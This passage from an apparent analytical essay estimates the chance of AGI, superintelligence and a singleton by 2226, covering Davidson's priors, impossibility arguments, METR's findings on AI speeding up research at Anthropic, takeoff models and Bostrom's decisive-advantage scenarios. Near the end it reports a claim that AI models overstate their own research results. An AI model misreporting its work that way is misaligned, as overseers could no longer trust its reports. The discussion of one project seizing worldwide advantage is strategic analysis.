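| Alexander | June 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | AGI |
| Alexander | June 2026 | AI could advance technology by a century in a year | 50% within 10 years of AGI | Superintelligence |
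| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within 2–3 years | AGI |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 | AGI |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | AI can take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | One field only |
| Patel, as Mowshowitz reports | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Superintelligence |

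## Setting a starting probability for a two-century period

All the forecasters above knew something about the AI of their day. A forecaster can also start from a probability that ignores AI's progress, which statisticians call a prior, and adjust it afterwards. Writing down the prior shows how much of the final forecast comes from recent news about AI.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson worked out a detailed prior for AGI, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field. Once a year this person learns how many researchers and how much computation the field uses, and that AGI still doesn't exist. Davidson asks what probability this person should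 assign to AGI.

### From sunrises to AGI

Davidson starts from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If all you know is that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, the rule puts the chance that it rises tomorrow at (N + 1)/(N + 2). Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the outset that every value of that chance was equally likely. For AGI, each year is a trial, and the 64 years from 1957 to 2020 were all failures. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

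Applied in 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of work and 91% within ten years, which is too optimistic because ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, since it becomes 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month. Davidson argues that someone who starts out this optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 years of failure.

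He therefore replaces Laplace's 1/2 with a much lower first-trial probability, 1/X. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(X + n). In the standard version of the model, this gives AGI an even chance of arriving within the first X − 1 years. Choosing 1/300 therefore means that, as of 1956, AGI had an even chance of arriving within about three centuries.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

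Davidson chooses X by looking at reference classes, giving most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. For example, physicists had an atom bomb by 1945, though they didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years, but he admits a list of successes is a biased sample. He concludes that AGI deserved at least a 5% chance in its first fifty years, which means an X of about 1,000 or less.

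A second class contains technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson counts two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Two events in 10,000 years is one per 5,000 years, which would give about a 4% chance of another in the next two centuries if the rate were constant. But technology now improves far faster than it did in the Stone Age, and if the chance of a transformation rises in proportion to technological progress, Davidson gets an annual chance of between 1/130 and 1/40 for the modern era. Even 1/130 a year comes to 79% over two centuries, so the estimate depends heavily on a judgment about how the chance changes with progress. These figures are upper limits for AGI because the next transformative technology might be something else.

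The other two classes count for less. Researchers are working on many ambitious technologies besides AGI, and a forecaster who gave each a high first-trial probability would predict more breakthroughs per decade than have occurred. The research group AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being settled in the next year of research, but Davidson doubts that building AGI is much like proving a conjecture.

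His preferred range is 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as a central guess, and he thinks it would be hard to defend anything below 1/3,000 or above 1/50. Reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon. Of these, only flying to the moon has been achieved, so someone who thinks AGI belongs on that list would choose a much larger X.

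*Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter companion piece by Davidson, combines several versions of the model and gives AGI about an 8% chance by 2036 (range 1–18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5–35%). These figures use no information from after 2020 and deliberately leave out how good AI had become by then, so they are a historical baseline and should not be quoted as a current forecast.

### The calculation for 2226

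Davidson stopped at 2100, but his model extends easily. The next year fails with probability (X + n − 1)/(X + n), the year after with probability (X + n)/(X + n + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels. The chance of success at some point in the next m years is

P = m / (X − 1 + n + m)

If AGI does not arrive in the next few weeks, there will have been 70 failed years by the end of 2026. The two centuries from 2027 to 2226 give m = 200. For X = 300, the chance is 200/(299 + 70 + 200) = 200/569, or about 35%.

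| First-trial probability | Even chance of AGI, as seen in 1956, within | Chance in 2027–2226 | Chance if failures count for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 49 years | 63% | 43% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 54% | 39% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 35% | 28% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 16% | 14% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 years | 6% | 6% |

The last column changes a setting that Davidson calls the number of virtual successes. The standard model behaves as if the forecaster had already seen one imaginary success and X − 1 imaginary failures before 1956. Halving both numbers leaves the first-trial probability the same but gives it less weight, so real failures lower the estimate faster. Davidson thinks any number of virtual successes between a half and one is reasonable. The choice hardly affects his 2036 figures, but it matters more for later dates.

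The choice of X still matters most. The formula adds the 70 years of failure to X − 1, so they make much difference only if X is small. Including them lowers the two-century probability from 67% to 54% for X = 100, but only from 17% to 16% for X = 1,000.

Moving the start date changes the estimate less. Humans have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and Davidson estimates that the years from then to 1956, weighted by how fast technology was improving, are equivalent to about 139 modern years. Counting these as additional years of failure lowers the central estimate from 35% to 28%. Starting instead in 2000, around when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, raises it to 38%.

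These figures are for AGI, and superintelligence could take longer. A further thirty years could ruin a ten-year forecast but matters less over two centuries. With that delay, AGI would have to arrive by 2196, which lowers the central figure from 35% to about 32%.

Even so, 35% is far below the 78% to over 99% that the 2023 survey of AI researchers implies for 2226. A forecaster who starts with Davidson's central guess needs evidence about AI itself to justify a final estimate near the survey's.

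### Counting researchers or computation

Ten thousand people are more likely to solve a problem in a year than ten people are. Davidson therefore tries counting trials by research effort. Each trial is a fixed percentage increase in all the work done so far, so going from 100 to 200 researcher-years counts the same as going from 1,000 to 2,000. This allows for discoveries getting harder as a field matures. A field growing at about 4% a year, typical of American research since 1930, gets one trial a year. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, which gives between two and three trials a year and raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

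Counting computation raises the probability further, to about 15%. Davidson assumes that a 5% increase in the computation behind the largest AI system is equivalent to a 1% increase in research effort, so one trial takes a 20% increase. Computation was growing much faster than that because chips were getting cheaper and developers were spending more. But part of the rise occurs because Davidson gives half the weight in this version to a late start date, which excludes most of the failures.

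Over two centuries, much of this advantage can disappear. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4.3% after that, as Davidson assumes in his projections to 2100. For X = 300, the chance by 2226 is then about a third, slightly below the calendar-year figure, because the rapid growth before 2026 also adds failed trials. If 11% growth continued until 2226, the chance would be about half, but the workforce would have to grow a billionfold, which is possible only if most of the researchers are machines.

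### What the reviewers disliked

The economist Robin Hanson begins his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), which discusses a draft of the report, by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text, so that readers have to dig for them. That worry is fair for a long report whose answer depends mainly on one judgment, the choice of X.

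Another academic reviewer objected to giving a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads, though we know much more about the first. The reviewer wanted several weighted priors and a way of making decisions that accounts for the lack of confidence. The reviewer also pointed out that a government might turn against AI, or that one country might attack another to stop it from building AGI first. Either event would change the yearly chance of success, which the basic model treats as unknown but fixed. This matters more for a forecast to 2226 than for one to 2036 because such events have more time to happen.

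Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, meaning repeated attempts with the same chance of success. A commenter on the copy posted to the discussion site LessWrong objects more bluntly, calling the prior "useless" and arguing that there is no clear-cut first trial and so no sensible probability to give it.

I think the commenter is right that nobody has good intuitions about 1957. But a forecaster can set X just as well by asking how long AGI seemed likely to take, instead of considering the first trial. Davidson also tried models in which AGI needs several breakthroughs in a row. These models make success very unlikely in the early decades, which is more realistic, but after some decades their annual chance of success comes within a factor of two of the simple model's. This is reassuring about the simple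 model's shape, but it doesn't help set X.

### Could machine superintelligence be impossible?

A longer period doesn't make AGI more likely if AGI is impossible. Davidson's central estimate starts with a 10% probability that it is, and each year without AGI raises that probability a little. The size of the increase depends on how unlikely those failures would be if AGI were possible. In the EA Forum thread *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he describes a forecaster who initially gives 20% to impossibility and the rest to Laplace's rule. By 2020 the probability of impossibility has risen to 92%, because Laplace's rule made such a long run of failures very unlikely. With X = 300, an initial 10% rises only to about 12% by the end of 2026, and allowing for impossibility lowers the chance of AGI by 2226 from 35% to 31%.

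Whether 10% is reasonable depends on the arguments. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, a body and brain in constant exchange with a changing environment, and that mathematics can model such systems only partially, so no program can reproduce what such a system does. Their earlier paper, *Why machines do not understand* (2023), compares a machine's version of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partially emulates the weather.

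The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history matches the average over all possible histories. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble that multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows 5% a round. But over many rounds, a typical player gets about one good round for each bad one. Each such pair multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. Machine learning assumes that the data a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so this assumption always fails and good results in training don't guarantee good results in use.

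The argument is weak where it moves from "no guarantee" to "impossible". People have no guarantee either. They learn from a limited past and often cope badly with the same changing world, but they still count as intelligent. A superintelligence would only have to cope better than they do.

Landgrebe and Smith also answer the objection that a computer could simulate a brain, since brains are physical. They accept that the mind is physical but say nobody could obtain the model, which would need the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They add that even an exact simulation would not predict an open environment. But a simulated person who handled the unexpected only as well as a real one would already be human-level AI. The remaining difficulty is getting the model, and a simulation might not need every particle. Although this difficulty could last two centuries, it is practical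 rather than mathematical.

Other attempted proofs have similar gaps. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) examines a claimed proof that no feasible amount of computation could produce AGI through learning. The claim concerned learning from examples of situations and behaviour, but the proof allowed almost any distribution of data, including ones far harder to learn than human behaviour. The paper adds that nobody has proved AGI inevitable either.

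An older argument, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, holds that human mathematicians can do something machines can't, because they can see truths that no consistent formal system can prove. Alan Turing replied that the theorem limits only machines that never make mistakes, and that intelligence doesn't require infallibility. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* disputes this reply, arguing that machines with random errors face the same limits on what they can compute. Even if that is right, the original argument works only if humans escape those limits, and nobody has shown that they do.

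Sceptics also have a poor record on specific predictions. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cites prominent claims that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go. These failures should lower confidence in similar claims, though they can't refute them. Human brains show that matter can produce general intelligence, but not that it can produce far greater intelligence, so the probability assigned to impossibility should be somewhat higher for superintelligence than for AGI.

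### Shortages, collapse and bans

Shortages of electricity, chips or training data could hold AI back for decades, but they are unlikely to do so for two centuries. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from far less text than a language model does, so AI's enormous requirements are a result of current methods.

Computation could be a lasting barrier if developing AGI takes as much of it as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed, a pessimistic case that Davidson considers. His colleague Ajeya Cotra put that amount at about 10⁴¹ operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest system he considered in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³. If the price of computation halved every two and a half years and spending stayed flat, closing that gap would take about 145 years. Ordinary chips can't improve for that long, because physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of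 information. But Davidson thinks the evolutionary figure is probably too high. He estimates that one human brain performs 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years, about three times what GPT-3 took.

Civilisational collapse is a barrier to superintelligent AI if it lasts past the deadline. A nuclear war in 2040 might destroy the chip industry, but survivors would have more than 180 years to rebuild it. The same war in 2200 would probably leave too little time to recover and develop superintelligent AI, and human extinction would prevent its development whenever it happened.

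A ban would have to hold almost everywhere for generations. Scott Alexander considers a pause between the United States and China 40% likely, but it would only delay superintelligence unless later governments kept renewing it. Enforcement would also get harder if computation kept getting cheaper. If its price halved every two and a half years, a project that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a thousand dollars in fifty years. A lasting ban would therefore probably have to restrict chips as well as AI research. A world government strong enough to enforce such a ban might itself be a singleton.

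### Arrival against a permanent barrier

A simple model treats arrival and permanent barriers as competing risks. Let h be the annual rate at which superintelligence arrives, b the annual rate at which something permanently prevents it, and T the number of years. The chance that neither has happened by year t is exp(−(h + b)t). Multiplying this by h and adding up over all the years gives

P = h/(h + b) × (1 − exp(−(h + b)T))

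The first factor is the chance that arrival comes before a barrier, if either eventually happens. The second is the chance that either happens within T years. With h = 2% a year, b = 0.2% a year and T = 200, the first factor is 91% and the second is 99%, so P is about 90%.

These rates are illustrative, but they show why a long horizon changes which obstacles matter:

| Assumption, with h = 2% a year | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 200 years |
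|---|---|---|
| No delay and no barrier | 33.0% | 98.2% |
| Ten-year delay, no barrier | 18.1% | 97.8% |
| No delay, barrier rate of 0.2% a year | 32.4% | 89.8% |

A ten-year delay cuts the 20-year forecast almost in half but barely changes the 200-year one. The risk of a permanent barrier mainly lowers the 200-year forecast. Delays can also lower that forecast by leaving more time for a barrier to appear. If research stopped for the first fifty years while the barrier risk continued, the 200-year forecast would fall from 90% to 79%.

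The result also depends on h. The 2023 survey gives an h of about 3% a year for machines that can do every task and 0.75% for the automation of every occupation. With b = 0.2%, the chance of superintelligence by 2226 is 94% at the first rate and 67% at the second, if superintelligence followed soon after either milestone. Adding a barrier makes sense for the 3% figure, which assumes no major disruption to science, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts already allow for wars and slowdowns, so adding one there would count them twice.

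Forecasters should account separately for the possibility that superintelligent AI is impossible, because this is either true from the start or never true. A forecaster who gives it a 10% probability should multiply the 90% estimate by 0.9, which gives 81%.

When h is uncertain, the right probability is the average of the formula's results for each possible h, weighted by how likely each is. If a forecaster thinks h is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%, the formula gives 90% and 28%, which average 59%. Putting the average rate, 1.1%, into the formula gives 78%, which is too high. Davidson's model includes this kind of uncertainty, so its annual chance of AGI keeps falling as the failures add up. For X = 300, it falls from 1/370 in 2027 to 1/569 in 2226.

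## Updating on current trends in AI progress

A forecaster who takes a 35% chance of AGI by 2226 from Davidson's model has not yet used any evidence about what AI can do. To update on that evidence with Bayes' rule, the forecaster converts the probability to odds of 35 to 65 and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing today's AI if AGI will arrive by 2226, divided by the probability of seeing it if AGI will not. If the ratio is 10, the odds become 350 to 65, a probability of 84%. A ratio of 3 gives 62%, and a ratio of 30 gives 94%.

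The ratio is a judgment. Someone who thinks machine learning will improve quickly and then stall just short of AGI would expect much the same progress either way, so their ratio is close to 1. Most of the recent evidence also concerns the narrower question of how soon AI will be able to take over AI research.

### From brains to benchmarks

Early forecasters compared computers with brains. In 1988 Hans Moravec used the number of operations a brain performs each second to predict AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report instead estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a system like a human brain, and when developers would be able to afford that much. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the report's median was 2050 for AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

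Cotra predicted developers' spending and the price of computation fairly accurately, but expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year when the actual rate was nearer 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second.

Forecasters use effective compute to put algorithms and hardware on one scale. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, defines it by how much more computation an older model's developers would have needed, using the algorithms of their day, to match a newer model. If the newer model used twice the computation, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same result, effective compute rose fourfold.

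### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project also uses effective compute, but it estimates how much AGI will need from benchmark results instead of the brain. Its model, published in December 2025, passes through these milestones:

- Automated coder: AI that can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff.
- Superhuman AI researcher: AI that can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, so that the developer no longer needs human researchers.
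- Top-expert-dominating AI: AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence: AI that is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first stage begins with METR's coding time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would take to do the longest coding tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. The project extrapolates this trend, guesses what horizon an automated coder would have, and works out the effective compute needed to get there. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, which would delay the milestone, and for help from AI, which would bring it forward. The project also expects the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every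 length would have an infinite horizon.

In the second stage, the AI gains what the project calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions and learning from experiments. Coding skill speeds up experiments but doesn't improve the choice of which ones to run. Once AI has both skills, people no longer limit the research, and in the third stage AI improves AI until it reaches superintelligence or runs out of ways to improve. The project admits that translating research skill into general ability is the roughest part of its model.

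Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, wondered whether it was a month or a hundred years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that in April 2026 he cut his estimate of the required horizon at 80% reliability from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2, thought the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and estimated that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the method predicts an automated coder in May 2028.

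Estimates of current uplift vary widely. An experiment by METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, while a staff survey at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an average of 4. This difference changes the forecast less than one would expect because the growth is exponential. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a starting uplift of 1.1 gives a forecast of October 2029, and a starting uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

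The builders' own medians for an automated coder also take in considerations outside the model:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The dates had previously moved later. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's earlier model had, mostly because its builders had corrected how they treated AI's contribution to research.

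### How fast progress at Anthropic became

From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team saw internal data on unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

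The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found this index rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

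Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in spring 2026 and otherwise steady progress. That reading no longer fits when unreleased internal models are included.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's judgment that nothing obvious would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

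Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects AI to roughly double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic, which has the fullest view of the data, was more cautious. In a securities filing that same week, it said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

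### From a doubling to forecasts for 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's two figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Attributing 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's range, and 1.3 if the correct total is 1.4, the figure for all developers, rather than 2.

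Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based distributions, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. How much this surprise should change a forecast depends on how reliable the measurement is. Suppose someone gave the old model a 90% probability and gave 10% to a faster model in which a speed-up this large had a 40% chance. If the speed-up were certainly real, the faster model's probability would rise to 53%. But METR might report such a figure by mistake. If that possibility raised the chance of such a report under the old model to 15%, the faster model's probability would rise only to 23%.

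Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of dating the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in labour exponentially | Mid-2028 |
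| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks, because they draw heavily on data from one company. The last method also relies on a small, unusual set of runs from a model whose predictions had just proved wrong, and those runs may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. The group investigated what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

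Every forecaster in the update now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Top-expert-dominating AI would meet most definitions of AGI, but neither milestone is superintelligence.

### What decides whether takeoff is fast

Once AI does AI research, each advance can speed up the next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this feedback loop in three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Without extra computing power, the loop accelerates only if each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before.

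Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes q times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q) years, or n years if q is 1.

| q | 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.8 years | 3.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.0 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 7.4 years | 26 years | 187 years |

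If q is 0.7, any number of doublings would fit into three years and four months. In practice, software would reach some limit first, but the improvement before then could be enormous. If q is 1.2, the first few doublings look similar, but the later ones take decades.

Each further improvement takes more work as researchers use up the easy ideas, which raises q, but better AI supplies more and better research, which lowers it. The AI Futures Project estimates a similar ratio for doublings of AI's contribution to software research, counting only improvements in research taste. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* used about 0.7. In its December model, the median was 1.2, but 38% of runs fell below 1 and 17% fell below 0.7. So even within one general picture of takeoff, the model's outcomes ranged from an intelligence explosion to progress that fizzles out.

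The supply of chips for experiments also limits progress. Under Cobb-Douglas, a common economic formula, with labour and computing equally important, progress is proportional to the square root of their product, so a hundred times as much labour on the same chips gives only ten times the progress. Under stricter formulas, extra labour soon stops helping at all. Davidson argues that a doubling of speed, achieved mainly through labour, rules out the strictest views that some economists hold. A bottleneck could still appear later, which he always considered more plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger training scales, in which case progress would have to wait for bigger computers.

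Tasks that resist automation set a separate limit. If AI makes 90% of a project's work instantaneous while people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the project can run at most ten times as fast. If people still do 30%, the limit is about 3.3 times. Similar delays can remain even when people do none of the work. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their model to include the time needed to train a new system before developers can benefit from better software, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

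METR's findings moved Davidson strongly towards an early date for fully automated research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. In December 2025, Lifland gave superintelligence a 30% chance of following an automated coder within one year and a 60% chance within three.

### How much research AI can do

Cotra uses METR's doubling to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. If hardware and software each supply half of normal progress, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software supplies two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for doubt about AI's share, Cotra uses 2 to 3. Under Cobb-Douglas, labour counts for only half of software progress, so it has to increase by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises Cotra's guess to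 about 10. This would be like giving each researcher ten days to think, write and talk for every calendar day.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12, which fits. But data on code output suggest a smaller effect. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. METR (2026) calculated that this would make researchers 2.83 times as productive if they used to spend half their time coding and the new code is as good as the old. Applying Cotra's steps to that figure gives software progress 1.7 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. These estimates exclude any help with work other than coding and any gains since June. On the other hand, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

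Self-reported productivity gains from AI have been hard to interpret all year. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in April, but Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey said AI made them about three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

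Experiments that measure how much AI helps developers are likely to understate the gain. METR (2026) found that many developers now refuse to take part because they might have to work without AI, and those who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most.

AI shows large gaps in ability when tested directly on research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) accept that AI can write research software, build datasets and tune a system to a defined metric, but they see an obvious gap in its ability to carry out a whole research project.

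Researchers at Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with an important idea unaided. They asked the models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, which humans developed, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The test covered only one invention, and few human researchers could have matched the published technique on demand.

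Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". If models overstate their own results, a laboratory that let them direct research would have to check their work closely.

METR and Epoch could both be right. AI can double a laboratory's pace by doing a great deal of engineering while people still choose the direction, and METR itself found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. But Epoch's result counts against February 2027, the earliest date in the table of methods, because in the typical run behind that date AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's by September 2026. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better than the ones Epoch tested, but probably not by enough to remove the doubt about that date.

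### Five years and two hundred years

Davidson's central prior puts the probability of AGI at 1.3% within the next five years and 35% within the next two hundred. A high five-year forecast therefore has to rest almost entirely on evidence about current AI.

New evidence of acceleration also affects the two periods differently. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, a 60% chance of arriving later but by 2226, and a 20% chance of not arriving by 2226. The forecaster then sees METR's findings and judges them three times as likely if AGI arrives by the end of 2031 as in either of the other cases.

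| | By the end of 2031 | 2032–2226 | Not by 2226 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| After | 43% | 43% | 14% |

The five-year probability more than doubles, while the two-century probability rises from 80% to 86%. Most of the probability added to the next five years comes from futures in which AGI would have arrived later, but still by 2226. If METR's estimate turned out to be badly wrong, the forecaster would have to lower the five-year probability by 23 points but the two-century probability by only 6.

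For the longer period, the exact speed-up matters less than how much of the work AI can already do. Engineers at a leading developer can now direct and review code instead of typing it, which is strong evidence against AGI being centuries away, even if the true speed-up is only a factor of 1.1. A likelihood ratio of 10 or more seems reasonable, which would raise Davidson's 35% to at least 84%. A forecaster who started from the survey of AI researchers should update less, because those respondents had already seen the AI of 2023.

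Takeoff speed also has little effect on whether superintelligence arrives by 2226, although it matters a great deal for whether one developer could get far ahead of its rivals. Even in the slow case above, software took 187 years to improve a million-fold with no additional chips. If AGI arrived in the 2030s, that improvement would be complete just in time for 2226.

Some of the remaining doubt is about whether the trends will continue. Even forecasters with early medians allow for a long delay. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would be no AGI even in 2050, and in August Lifland gave a 10% chance that not even an automated coder would exist by late 2070. The AI Futures Project expects a trend to last about as long as it already has, and would not confidently extend the coding trend for thirty years.

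The rest concerns a permanent catastrophe, a lasting ban, or a barrier that makes superintelligence impossible. METR's data provide almost no evidence about how likely those are, though faster progress leaves less time for a catastrophe or a ban to come first.

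## Reading existing probabilities of a singleton

Thousands of AI researchers have given dates for human-level AI, but far fewer people have published a probability for a singleton. These probabilities come from a few individuals who posted lists of their beliefs, some forum comments, and prediction-site questions with 18 to 147 participants. They range from "much less than one percent" to 75%, in large part because the forecasters were estimating different things.

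### Some singleton, eventually

Bostrom judged, without giving a date, that a singleton of some kind is more likely than not, which could mean any probability above 50%. AI was only one of the routes he described. A breakthrough in molecular nanotechnology could also give one agency a decisive lead, and a war fought with weapons of mass destruction might build support for a world authority, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. But he also noted that wide use of cryptography could make centralised control harder.

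In *Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the fifth chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the narrower question of whether one AI project would get far ahead of the others. He thought it "highly unlikely" that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and highly likely that several would go through a slow one at the same time. He thought a medium takeoff could involve either one project or several at once.

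To get a single number from this, a reader has to translate the words into percentages and add a probability for each takeoff speed. Suppose "highly unlikely" means 5%, "highly likely" means 95%, and the chance for a medium takeoff is 50%. Someone who gives fast, medium and slow takeoffs probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40% gets a 41% chance that one project goes through takeoff alone. With 60%, 30% and 10%, the chance is 73%. These figures are not the chance of a singleton, because two projects can overlap and still finish far apart, and the winner might not use its advantage. Bostrom notes that the United States may have had a decisive advantage when it alone possessed nuclear weapons.

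Readers disagree about how much Bostrom claimed in the book. Brundage, in *Superintelligence review*, summarises the chapter as arguing that a single project *might* get far enough ahead to achieve its goals worldwide. Robin Hanson complained in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Overcoming Bias, 2017) that Bostrom "basically just assumes the scenario" of one small AI system suddenly overtaking the world. Brundage's summary fits the chapter's conditional wording better.

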